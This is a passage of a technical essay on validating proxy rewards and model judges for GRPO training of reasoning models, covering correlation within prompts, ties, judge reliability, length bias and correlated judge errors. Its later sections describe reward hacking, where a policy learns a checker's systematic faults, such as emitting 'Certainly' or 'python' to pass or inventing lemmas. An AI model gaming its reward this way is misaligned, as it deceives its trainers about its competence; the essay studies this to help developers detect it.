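On the first prompt of the example, the proxy gives the three traces advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, while the judge would give −1.22, 0 and +1.22. On this prompt, a proxy with a global correlation of 0.90 would therefore push the policy in the wrong direction. The formula does not depend on where the rewards come from, and *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) applies it to hand-written rewards for format and length.

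The same is mostly true of training methods that don't subtract a group average. If every output for a prompt receives the same bonus, the bonus adds noise to the updates but doesn't change them on average, because a model can't make all outputs for a prompt more likely at once.

### A benchmark with the two figures side by side

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured both correlations on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four responses from Meta's Llama models: two from the 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the 405-billion-parameter model. According to the paper, the judge was GPT-5, which scored each response from 0 to 100. The reference was a stored label between 0 and 1 for each response.

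The main outcome was *recovery*, the share of the possible gain from best-of-4 selection that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{label of the judge's pick} - \text{label of a random pick}}{\text{label of the best response} - \text{label of a random pick}}$$

with each label averaged over prompts. If four responses have labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick is worth 0.74 on average. A judge that gives all four the same score does no better, so its recovery is 0.

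The global correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.30. Recovery was 21.0%, and the judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. With these shares, the remainders contribute only 0.06 of the 0.47 under the formula above. A judge that could not tell responses to the same prompt apart would still have reached a global correlation of about 0.41.

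If scores and labels are jointly normal with no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, r. A response whose score is one standard deviation above its prompt's average then has an expected label r standard deviations above average. The top score is, on average, as many standard deviations above the mean as the best label is, so choosing the top-scoring response brings r times the possible gain, which would be 27% here. Actual recovery was lower, probably in part because of ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. On 99% of prompts at least two responses shared the top score, so the choice among them was random.

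Landesberg repeated the comparison in other settings. One used math problems from Frick and colleagues' data, with 32 answers per problem and correctness as the label. Another, the closest to GRPO, drew four responses per prompt from a single model and used GPT-5.2's scores as labels.

| Test | Global r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 5,000 prompts | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21.0% |
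| GPT-5.2, 500 prompts | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same prompts | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, same prompts | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, same prompts | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, same prompts | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |
| Mathematics, 512 problems | 0.38 | 0.30 | 30% |
| One model's responses, 24 prompts | 0.70 | 0.29 | 2.2% |

The last row has the second-highest global correlation, 0.70, but by far the lowest recovery, 2.2%. The recovery figure is very imprecise because there are only 24 prompts, but the row illustrates that a global correlation of 0.70 doesn't guarantee high recovery. The gap between the two correlations is smaller on the mathematics problems, where 70% of the variance in correctness lies within prompts.

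For the five judges in the middle of the table, however, ranking by global correlation matches the ranking by recovery exactly, while ranking by within-prompt correlation reverses Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. So a developer who compares several proxies on one fixed sample may get the right ranking from the global figure. But that figure doesn't carry over from one sample to another, and five judges are too few to show how often it ranks proxies correctly.

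Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This threshold comes from a rough curve on which a correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery. The judge in the main test had a correlation of 0.27 but recovered only 21%, so the curve looks optimistic.

The origin of the labels is also a problem. Landesberg takes them as given from an earlier dataset, apparently the one Landesberg and Narayan (2025) built for *Causal Judge Evaluation* from Arena prompts and the same set of models. That dataset's labels are scores from GPT-5, which the later paper names as its judge. If the labels are the same, the main test compares model scores with model scores, possibly from the same model, and involves no human ratings. The result is harder to interpret because GPT-5 recovered 79.8% in a pilot on 40 prompts when it scored responses one at a time.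 The split into averages and remainders is algebra, so it holds for any labels, but it would be unwise to quote the 21.0% as a fact about GPT-5.

### What carries over to a formula

In Landesberg's study, the model judge is the scorer being tested. When a developer validates a proxy, the proxy is the scorer being tested and the judge supplies the labels. The correlation can be split in the same way, and the recovery measure still applies because it needs only two scores per trace. The study's numbers don't carry over, because tie rates vary between formulas and the share of variance between prompts depends on the task.

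One of Landesberg's remedies can't be applied to a formula. On 7,000 pairs of responses, asking the judge which of the two was better, instead of scoring each separately, cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores had tied but the labels differed, the judge nearly always chose one response, and it was right 78.5% of the time. So the judge could detect differences that were missing from its scores. A formula can only compare two traces by subtracting one score from the other, so the developer has to add a feature to break a tie.

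Having the judge compare responses directly may still give a developer better ratings, but the evidence is mixed. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad response, which inflated both recovery figures. When Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four responses, recovery was lower than when they scored each response separately. For GPT-4.1-mini, recovery on 100 prompts was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. For GPT-5, it was 68.6% and 79.8% on the pilot's 40 prompts.

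Rescaling scores does not improve selection. Landesberg fitted curves that converted the five judges' scores to the scale of the labels without changing their order. The global correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. A developer who tunes the shape of a proxy until it correlates better with the judge may likewise improve the validation figure without changing any best-of-n choice.

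Landesberg ran no training, so the link to GRPO rests only on the advantage formula. The formula shows which part of the score reaches an update, but not how much a policy improves after a thousand updates on a proxy with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27.

### Narrow samples and wide ones

Subtracting prompt averages doesn't remove the influence of the sample, because the choice of traces for each prompt matters too. Statisticians use the term *range restriction* for the drop in a correlation when a sample leaves out part of the range of quality. The real differences between traces shrink while the noise in the scores stays the same. Suppose the average proxy score rises in a straight line with the judge's rating, with the same scatter everywhere. If a filter on the ratings multiplies their standard deviation by u, the correlation changes from r to

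$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

Without any change to the proxy, a correlation of 0.60 falls to 0.35 when the filter halves the spread of the ratings, and one of 0.40 rises to 0.66 in a sample with twice the spread.

Keeping only traces with correct answers usually has this effect, because judges tend to rate those traces higher and the filter removes many of the low ratings. Mei and colleagues used only such traces, so their correlations would probably have been higher with wrong answers included, but that is no reason to include them. When the reward already gives points for a correct answer, the proxy is meant to distinguish between traces that get the same score from the answer check. Suppose four traces with wrong answers have ratings of 1, 2, 1, 2 and proxy scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, and four with correct answers have ratings of 4, 5, 4, 5 and proxy scores of 4, 4, 5, 5. The correlation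 is 0.90 over all eight traces but 0 among the correct ones. This proxy only detects correct answers, and comparing answers with the known solution does that better.

Mixing very weak and very strong traces has the opposite effect. Landesberg's dataset has a fifth response for each prompt, from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Adding it raised the global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at telling the four ordinary responses apart. Excluding ties, it correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs that included an unhelpful response and 67.6% of the others. Measuring within prompts did not prevent this inflation, because every prompt had its own unhelpful response. A developer gets the same inflation by pooling traces from a small model and a large one, or from the start and end of a training run. GRPO never makes those comparisons, because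 every output in a group comes from the same policy at the same point in training.

### Ties within a group

In some groups, many or all responses earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO little or nothing to compare. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this during training with two statistics. The tie rate is the share of pairs in a group with identical rewards, averaged over groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all rewards are identical. If six of eight responses earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, a rate of 54%, but the group still produces an update. Each of the six gets an advantage of +0.47 and the response with zero gets −2.56, so training moves the policy away from the worst response but does not distinguish among the six.

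The experiments used two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on medical and scientific questions. A judge model checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of points. In one version the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 10. Combining the two Qwen models, two judge models and two subjects gave eight settings. Compared with true-or-false marks, ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven.

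The models trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons on test questions. This is weak evidence by itself, since 16 coin tosses give ten or more heads 23% of the time. The results depended heavily on the judge. Models trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons when the judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, but in only three of eight when it was a much smaller Qwen model. Plausibly, finer scores help only if the extra distinctions are mostly right. However, ratings also lowered GPT-OSS-20B's measured accuracy in all four settings. The two accuracy measures may not be comparable, because accuracy for ratings gives partial credit for near misses and accuracy for true-or-false marks does not.

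Other results from the same study suggest that a higher tie rate does not always lead to a worse trained model. When GPT-OSS-20B marked the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's medical answers without first writing an explanation, the tie rate rose from 35% to 69% and the uniformity rate from 6% to 39%, yet the trained models scored almost the same on both medical tests (0.262 against 0.261, and 0.323 against 0.321). Having the small judge mark all criteria in one call raised the same policy's tie rate on science questions from 26% to 64%, and there both science scores fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues counted ties in only one training run per setting, so small differences in tie rates mean little.

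Adding a thousandth of a point per line would eliminate ties from a hand-designed reward, but in a group where everything else is equal, GRPO would turn these tiny differences into full-sized advantages for length. The advantage formula in *OR Else* (2026) has a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero, but the constant dampens such differences only if it is about as large as their spread. Landesberg saw a mild version of the problem when response length was included in the conversion of the judges' scores. Length broke ties, and recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but among pairs with different scores, the share in the right order fell by 3.7 points.

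### Drawing the sample

A validation for GRPO should use traces from the policy that the developer is about to train, with the same instructions, sampling temperature and length limit as in training. Reusing the training prompts with older traces isn't enough. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a conversion from a cheap judge's scores to GPT-5's scores on one model's responses, then tested it on four other sets of responses to the same prompts. The average error was close to zero on three sets, but on the fourth, which contained deliberately unhelpful responses, the converted scores were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was an extreme case, and the test measured average scores rather than the ranking of responses to the same prompt, but the conversion failed even though only the responses had changed. They recommend 50 to 200 fresh labels for each new policy.

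Each prompt needs several traces, ideally as many as a training group. Subtracting a prompt's average uses up one trace's worth of information, so 2,000 ratings leave 1,000 independent differences when spread over 1,000 prompts with two traces each, but 1,750 when spread over 250 prompts with eight each. Around a within-prompt correlation of 0.40, 1,750 differences would give a 95% interval of about ±0.04, or somewhat wider after resampling by prompt. However, 250 prompts cover fewer kinds of problem than 1,000.

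Generating traces and scoring them with the proxy takes little compute compared with the judge's ratings, so the developer can generate groups for several thousand prompts, sort the prompts into strata, and send a random selection from each stratum to the judge. The most useful way to sort them is by whether none, some or all of the answers in the group are correct. In groups with none or all correct, the answer reward is the same for every trace and the proxy alone determines the update. Groups with only one correct answer or only one wrong answer also deserve attention. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on questions where nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong. With seven correct answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for a wrong answer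 in an evenly split group.

The developer can also stratify prompts by subject, typical length, and whether any trace hit the length limit. The sample should always include whole groups, because picking individual traces changes the mix that the proxy ranks. Groups in which the proxy gives every trace the same score should stay in, since they will also occur in training. Rare strata need extra prompts to give a usable figure, and the developer then has to reweight the prompts when computing the overall correlation. If prompts with a trace that hit the length limit make up 5% of the training data and 25% of the sample, each gets a weight of 0.2 and every other prompt a weight of 1.27.

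Within each stratum, it is safer to pick prompts for rating at random than to pick those that look uncertain because the proxy's top scores are close. Landesberg simulated picking by close scores for a model judge. With labels for a quarter and half of the prompts, the variance of the estimate was 1.2 and 2.0 times as large as with a random sample of the same size. Close scores were a poor guide to where the labels differed most.

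## How far the judge can stand in for expert judgement

A careful sample makes the correlation between proxy and judge more trustworthy, but whether the judge's ratings match those of experts is a separate question. One way to approach it is to treat the judge as a measuring instrument and split its rating of trace i into four parts:

$$j_i = q_i + c + d_i + e_i$$

Here q is the average rating that many experts would give the trace. The constant c is a bias that affects every trace equally, such as scoring everything half a point too low. The persistent error d varies between traces but stays the same each time the judge rates a given trace, such as an extra half point for long traces. The random error e changes each time the judge rates the trace.

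The constant cancels out of every correlation, unless it pushes ratings against the end of the scale. A lenient judge may give a 5 both to traces that experts would rate 4 and to traces that they would rate 5, and then the difference is lost. Random error lowers the correlation with the proxy. Persistent error can lower or raise it, because the covariance of proxy and judge is

$$\text{cov}(p,j) = \text{cov}(p,q) + \text{cov}(p,d)$$

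If the proxy gives high scores to the same traces that the judge overrates, the last term is positive and the proxy looks better than it is.

### Correcting for random error

A judge's reliability, R, is the share of the variance in its ratings that does not come from random error. A developer can estimate it by having the judge rate every trace twice, independently, and correlating the two sets of ratings. Random error increases the variance of the ratings but not their covariance with the proxy, so it shrinks the correlation by a factor of √R. Statisticians call this attenuation, and dividing by the same factor corrects for it:

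$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R}}$$

With an observed correlation of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.70, the corrected correlation is 0.48. This estimates how well the proxy would correlate with the average of a very large number of ratings of each trace. The proxy needs no correction because its code gives the same trace the same score every time. The correction scales the confidence interval by the same factor, so for 100 independent traces the interval from 0.22 to 0.55 becomes 0.26 to 0.66. Uncertainty about the reliability widens it further.

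Averaging several ratings per trace reduces the random error. If a single rating has reliability R, the average of k ratings has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). Four ratings therefore raise the reliability from 0.70 to 0.90, and the developer should then observe a correlation of about 0.45.

The correction misleads if the reliability and the correlation come from different kinds of comparison. Suppose the reliability R is 0.70 over all traces pooled, and half of the variance in the ratings comes from differences between prompts. Random error makes up 0.30 of the total variance, and all of it falls within prompts, where the variance is only 0.50, so the reliability within prompts is (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 0.40. A within-prompt correlation of 0.40 should therefore be corrected to 0.63, but using the pooled reliability gives 0.48.

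More seriously, repeated ratings measure only random error. A judge that rates by length alone and always gives the same trace the same rating has a reliability of 1. If the proxy and the judge share a persistent error, the observed correlation is already too high, and correcting for unreliability raises it further.

### What the link to experts leaves open

Suppose a developer knows that proxy and judge correlate at a, and that judge and experts correlate at b on the same traces. These two figures only confine the correlation between proxy and experts to a range:

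$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r_{\text{proxy, experts}} \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Suppose the reward correlates with the judge at a = 0.40, and the judge correlates with experts at b = 0.73, the correlation between judge and human ratings in *Filtered Reasoning Score*. The correlation between the reward and experts could then be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.92, so even its sign is uncertain. This is only an illustration, because the 0.73 comes from other traces. A positive correlation is certain only if a² + b² is greater than 1. With a = 0.40, the judge would have to correlate with experts at more than 0.92.

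To see where the range comes from, split the proxy's scores and the experts' ratings each into the part that a straight line predicts from the judge's rating and a remainder. If m is the correlation between the two remainders, then

$$r_{\text{proxy, experts}} = ab + m\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

The ends of the range correspond to m = −1 and m = 1. Reaching either would mean that, among traces with the same rating from the judge, the proxy's score predicted the experts' ratings perfectly. Real scores and ratings contain a lot of unrelated variation, which keeps m well away from both extremes. The plausible values still differ widely, as the same a and b show:

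| Situation | m | Correlation of proxy and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts differ only through the judge's random error | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| The two remainders are unrelated | 0 | 0.29 |
| The judge shares enough of the proxy's bias to cancel the rest | −0.47 | 0 |

The first row uses the attenuation formula. If all of the judge's disagreement with experts is random error, its reliability is b², and dividing 0.40 by the square root of that reliability, 0.73, gives 0.55. People often multiply correlations in a chain, but multiplying a by b relies on the second row's assumption.

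Experts have to rate some of the traces that the proxy has scored, because more ratings from the judge cannot determine m. The expert ratings give the correlation between proxy and experts directly. With 200 independent traces, an observed value of 0.29 would have a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.41, far narrower than the range from −0.33 to 0.92. The judge is still useful for the thousands of traces that the experts never read.

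### How researchers have checked judges of reasoning

*Filtered Reasoning Score* used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, rating each trace from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (no contradictions or hidden leaps), coherence, utility and factuality. Ten people each rated 50 traces on the same scales without seeing the model's scores, giving 2,000 pairs of ratings across nine models and six benchmarks. The judge and human differed by at most one point in 78% of the pairs. This figure overstates their agreement, because two raters choosing scores at random would come that close 52% of the time.

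The correlation of 0.73 pools all models, benchmarks and qualities, so it may not hold for traces that answer the same prompt. The judge and the human raters also saw the correct answer. If both marked down traces with a wrong final answer, that alone would make their ratings agree, and this source of agreement would disappear in a sample of only correct traces, like the one Mei and colleagues used. Only one person rated each trace, so it is unknown how well the humans agreed with one another, and the description of the study doesn't mention whether they had any expertise. The paper also compared the judge with a process reward model, a network that scores individual steps. The two correlated at only 0.15 over the full range of traces, but at 0.78 among those the models produced with high confidence.

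Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, found weaker agreement on chess. They had gpt-oss-120b rate reasoning about chess positions from 1 to 10 on three criteria, and two of the researchers graded random samples blind. They left out traces that gpt-oss-120b had written, because models tend to favour their own outputs.

| Criterion | Correlation with expert 1 (96 traces) | Correlation with expert 2 (73 traces) |
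|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Efficiency | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Faithfulness | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Sum of all three | 0.57 | 0.39 |

All eight correlations differ significantly from zero, but a significant correlation can still be weak. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.24 runs from 0.01 to 0.45. If a proxy correlated at 0.40 with a judge whose correlation with experts was 0.39, the proxy's correlation with experts could be anywhere from −0.69 to almost 1. Agreement was highest on faithfulness, which here means that the final move follows from the reasoning. This is probably the easiest of the three to check without being good at chess.

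Dionisopoulos and colleagues deliberately did not ask the judge about factual accuracy, which they measured with a chess engine. The judge gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any chess training, 6.3 for reasoning quality, higher than Llama 4 Maverick's 5.8. Yet only 12% of the moves Qwen mentioned were legal, compared with 38% for Llama. A proxy could therefore agree closely with this judge and still reward fluent reasoning about illegal moves.

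In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B as a judge to check solutions to mathematics problems against a list of criteria for each problem. To measure random error, they had it check ten solutions ten times each, and its verdicts agreed with each other 98.3% of the time. But on 664 criteria from 100 solutions, it agreed with annotations by two of the paper's authors only 89.3% of the time (a kappa of 0.76). Because repeated checks disagreed so much less often, most of the disagreement with the annotators must come from persistent errors, whether the judge's or the annotators'. More readings by the same judge would not remove these errors.

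The same study compared the judge's verdicts with the correctness of the final answer. Solutions with correct answers included 74.2% of the recommended steps, compared with 24.7% for other solutions, a point-biserial correlation of 0.62. The correlation was −0.31 for known mistakes and 0.28 for bonus criteria such as a clever shortcut. Xie and colleagues conclude that the scores are meaningful indicators of reasoning quality, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-5 wrote the criteria by contrasting correct solutions with flawed ones, and the judge saw each solution's final answer, so the scores should correlate with correctness almost by design. Correctness is also an imperfect measure of sound reasoning. In a separate step-by-step check of about 1,000 solutions, half of the 388 with correct answers contained at least one step that a model judged wrong.

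Agreement is much higher when the judge only has to compare an answer with one that an expert wrote. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked answers to college exam questions as right or wrong. Their kappas against human annotations were 0.882 and 0.857 on 100 questions, and 0.834 and 0.827 on 500. The reference answers averaged about four words, and the judge saw only the last line of each response. This is strong evidence that a model can recognise the same answer in different words, but a response would still pass if its reasoning contained two errors that cancelled out. Su and colleagues leave longer reference answers and olympiad-style proofs to future work.

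Their results also show how little repeating a judgment can help. On the 100 questions, a majority vote over up to ten judgments from the Qwen model never raised its kappa above the 0.857 it reached with one. The model apparently made its few remaining errors nearly every time.

### Errors that the judge shares with the proxy

If a proxy rewards length, even a small bias towards length in the judge can make the two agree where length has nothing to do with quality. Suppose experts' ratings are unrelated to length, and 16% of the variance in the judge's ratings comes from a preference for long traces and the rest from the experts' view. The judge then correlates with experts at 0.92, which almost everyone would accept. A proxy that only counts words correlates with the judge at 0.40 and with experts at 0.

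Tests of current judges have given conflicting results on how common this bias is. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a bias related to length in all five of the 2026 language models it tested as judges, although position bias, in which the order of the responses affects the verdict, had almost disappeared. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias varies by model family, and that style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 before any attempt to reduce it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 for every judge in March and April 2026. It cautions that this doesn't show the problem is solved, because it used a single prompt template and switched off the models' built-in reasoning. Switching off reasoning would be expected to increase bias, if anything. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a judge that did not reason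 first was consistent only 73.86% of the time when length varied, and reasoning made it more robust to every bias tested.

These studies define bias differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. A general preference for length also doesn't necessarily carry over to reasoning traces. In Mei and colleagues' check, longer traces got slightly lower ratings, with correlations of about −0.15. A developer therefore has to test the judge they use on the kind of traces it will rate. A simple test is to pad some traces with sentences that add nothing, or number the steps without otherwise changing them, and have the judge rate both versions. If the ratings rise, a proxy that counts words or steps will look better than it is.

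It also helps to see how much of the correlation remains once length, L, is held constant:

$$r_{pj \cdot L} = \frac{r_{pj} - r_{pL}\,r_{jL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pL}^2)(1-r_{jL}^2)}}$$

If proxy and judge correlate at 0.40, proxy and length at 0.80, and judge and length at 0.45, the correlation between proxy and judge falls to 0.07 after controlling for length. Length then accounts for almost all of their agreement. The agreement could still reflect quality, since longer traces may be better on that task, but only expert ratings can settle whether they are.

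Using the same judge on both sides of a comparison can also create agreement, because both sides share its errors. *Filtered Reasoning Score* tests whether its score predicts how much reasoning improves when a developer picks a model's most confident trace instead of a random one. The correlation was 0.49 when GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings for both the score and the outcome, and 0.37 when Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the outcome instead. Shared errors could explain the drop, but the interval around the second figure, 0.13 to 0.56, is too wide to confirm this.

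Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so a judge from another company is a limited safeguard. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges pick the better of two responses and measured how strongly the judges' errors correlated. Among ten judges built from five small open models, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. Under the same correction as for several traces per prompt, ten such judges provide as much evidence as 3.5 judges with uncorrelated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three provide as much evidence as about 1.4 such independent judges. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as Gemini models did with one another.

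Part of the 0.56 error correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels, because good judges all appear to be wrong on a mislabelled pair. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, each judge is right on 96% of pairs, and the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the label mistakes. The measured accuracy would be 92% and the error correlation 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that random changes to the labels barely affected the correlation, but they report this for the ten weaker judges. Those judges make so many errors that a few bad labels make little difference.

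Other papers also find that models tend to disagree with human labels on the same items, and they too are uncertain why. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one language task, 8 in another and 4 in a third. Independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such item. The paper notes that some items may be harder than others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge. Its data could not show whether the cause was shared training or something else, such as overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

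A hand-designed formula isn't trained on data, so it doesn't automatically inherit these errors. It can acquire them if a language model wrote it, or if the developer adjusted it until it matched the judge. The policy can also share the judge's errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the same company or family, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. If a policy presents such a mistake in tidy, numbered steps, the formula and the judge may both reward it.

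### Whether experts agree any better

Defenders of model judges reply that experts don't agree perfectly either, and that a strong judge often matches an expert about as well as a second expert does. Good evidence supports this on moderately hard material. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts independently graded 65 answers. The best models' grades correlated with the final human grades as well as, or slightly better than, the experts' grades correlated with each other.

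The comparison slightly favours the models because the experts had discussed and resolved their disagreements beforehand, and a reconciled grade contains fewer slips than a single expert's. If two experts correlate at 0.80, an equally good third grader correlates at 0.80 with either of them but at 0.84 with their average. The result still suggests that the best models were close to expert level on this task.

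A judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other can still make more harmful errors. Averaging five experts' scores cancels much of their individual taste and carelessness, but averaging five readings by one judge leaves its persistent error in place. Experts can also agree too little to set a useful standard. Yeadon and colleagues' annotators chose the same first error only 43% of the time, so a judge could match that rate and still be a poor guide to where a trace goes wrong.

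On proofs, model judges have often fallen short of human graders. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a model with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. The two groups of assistants gave the same grade for solution quality 86.67% of the time, while the model matched the graduate assistants 67.33% of the time. On one later subproblem that depended on earlier ones, the figures were 93.33% and 33.3%. The model often found real mistakes but penalised them more severely, and it marked down steps that the course allowed students to skip. To the extent that the extra severity was uniform, it would reduce the correlation with human grades less than the rate of identical grades. Penalising skipped steps is worse for validation, because it favours long, explicit traces and therefore any proxy that counts steps.

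*RefGrader* (2025) found the opposite tendency on competition proofs. A model that graded each proof in a single pass gave too many points to proofs that deserved between 0 and 4, so its scores for worthless and half-correct arguments were too close together. A multi-step procedure with reference solutions did substantially better. For comparison, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites agreement of about 90.4% for right-or-wrong grading in mathematics competitions.

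Higher agreement figures for proofs sometimes come from averages over many solutions. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's scores for 170 models correlated with expert scores at 0.87. Like Frick and colleagues' rankings of whole models, this correlation is weak evidence about single outputs. Validating a proxy depends on individual traces, and the paper recommends human verification alongside the grader for individual results.

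The human grades used as a reference also need to be independent of the models. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) gave its human graders o4-mini's summaries of each proof, which the graders said made them faster and more accurate. The summaries could have pulled the graders toward the model's opinion, but the project found no significant difference in how often o4-mini and the graders agreed before and after it introduced them.

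A judge that can replace an expert on human writing may fail on a policy's output, which is written by a language model. *BenGER* (2026) tested this with legal reasoning in German. Two of six judges did well enough on human-written solutions to replace a randomly chosen reviewer. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, also passed a test against a single expert on these solutions, scoring 0.60 where 0.50 was enough. It scored 0 on solutions by language models. Its correlation with human grades for the correctness of the result fell from 0.76 to 0.62, and the correlations for several other criteria fell by at least as much. A developer who has validated a judge on student work therefore needs to repeat the check on the policy's own traces.

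## Systematic errors that a moderate correlation can hide

A validation can mislead its readers even when the judge is perfect. Suppose such a judge marks 100 traces as good or bad, and a proxy scores each one high or low.

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 45 | 10 |
| Bad | 10 | 35 |

The proxy is right about 80 of the 100 traces. With yes-or-no values on both sides, Pearson's r depends only on the four counts:

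$$r = \frac{45 \times 35 - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{55 \times 45 \times 55 \times 45}} = 0.60$$

The correlation is 0.60 whether the ten bad traces with high scores have unrelated faults or share one. Unrelated faults might be a dropped sign in one trace and a misread question in another. A shared fault might be relying on an invented lemma, such as "a number is divisible by 4 if its digits add up to a multiple of 4", which gives the right answer for 112 and the wrong one for 13.

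### Why a policy can learn only the shared fault

Suppose first that the proxy's errors are random, so that every bad trace has the same chance of a high score, 10 in 45, whatever its fault. Then suppose instead that the proxy gives a high score to every trace with an invented lemma and to no other bad trace. If a high score counts as 1 and a low score as 0, the averages are:

| Traces | Random errors | One shared fault |
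|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Bad, with an invented lemma | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Bad, with another fault | 0.22 | 0.00 |

With random errors, no kind of bad trace gets a higher reward on average than good traces do, so a policy can't raise its reward by producing more of that kind. With the shared fault, traces that invent a lemma get a higher average reward than good ones. If every prompt had this mix of traces and the groups were large, GRPO would give traces with invented lemmas an average advantage of +0.90 and good traces +0.54. A policy can also invent a lemma for almost any problem, so what it learns on one prompt carries over to others.

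Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by training two small models on sums of decimals and adding errors to a perfect answer checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning without changing the final accuracy much, but some systematic errors did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, report that accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the checker also accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", and 0.6% when the word was "python". A model that learned to write "Certainly" still did the sum, but one that learned to write "python" produced code followed by a made-up result.

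Random errors can be harmful too. The survey also cites a Llama model whose training collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions. And if a sample of 100 contains ten faults that look unrelated, the proxy may consistently mis-score each one, but one example of each is too few to show this.

The ten good traces with low scores matter too. If they share a feature, such as a short proof when the proxy rewards long ones, the policy will learn to avoid it. Egashira and colleagues found this kind of error less dangerous. When their checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. A developer who wants readable reasoning would still consider the change of language a failure.

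### What r² measures

Developers sometimes square the correlation and report that the proxy "explains 36% of the variance" in the judge's ratings. The square compares the errors of two predictions, one from the average rating alone and one from a straight line through the proxy's scores:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error with the proxy}}{\text{mean squared error without it}}$$

In the example, 55% of the traces are good. Predicting 0.55 for every trace gives a mean squared error of 0.248. Predicting 0.82 for high-scoring traces and 0.22 for low-scoring ones lowers the error by 36%, to 0.160.

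The proxy gets 80% of traces right, so 36% is not its accuracy, nor is it the share of good reasoning that the proxy measures. It's also a mistake to treat the other 64% as noise, because the mean squared error doesn't depend on which traces the errors belong to. It is the same for ten scattered faults as for ten invented lemmas.

Other summary statistics can also hide systematic errors. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight model judges that checked citations and found that judges with similar F1, a common measure of accuracy, differed substantially in how often they wrongly passed or wrongly failed a citation. A policy would learn different habits from a judge that passes too many citations than from one that fails too many.

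### Kinds of blind spot

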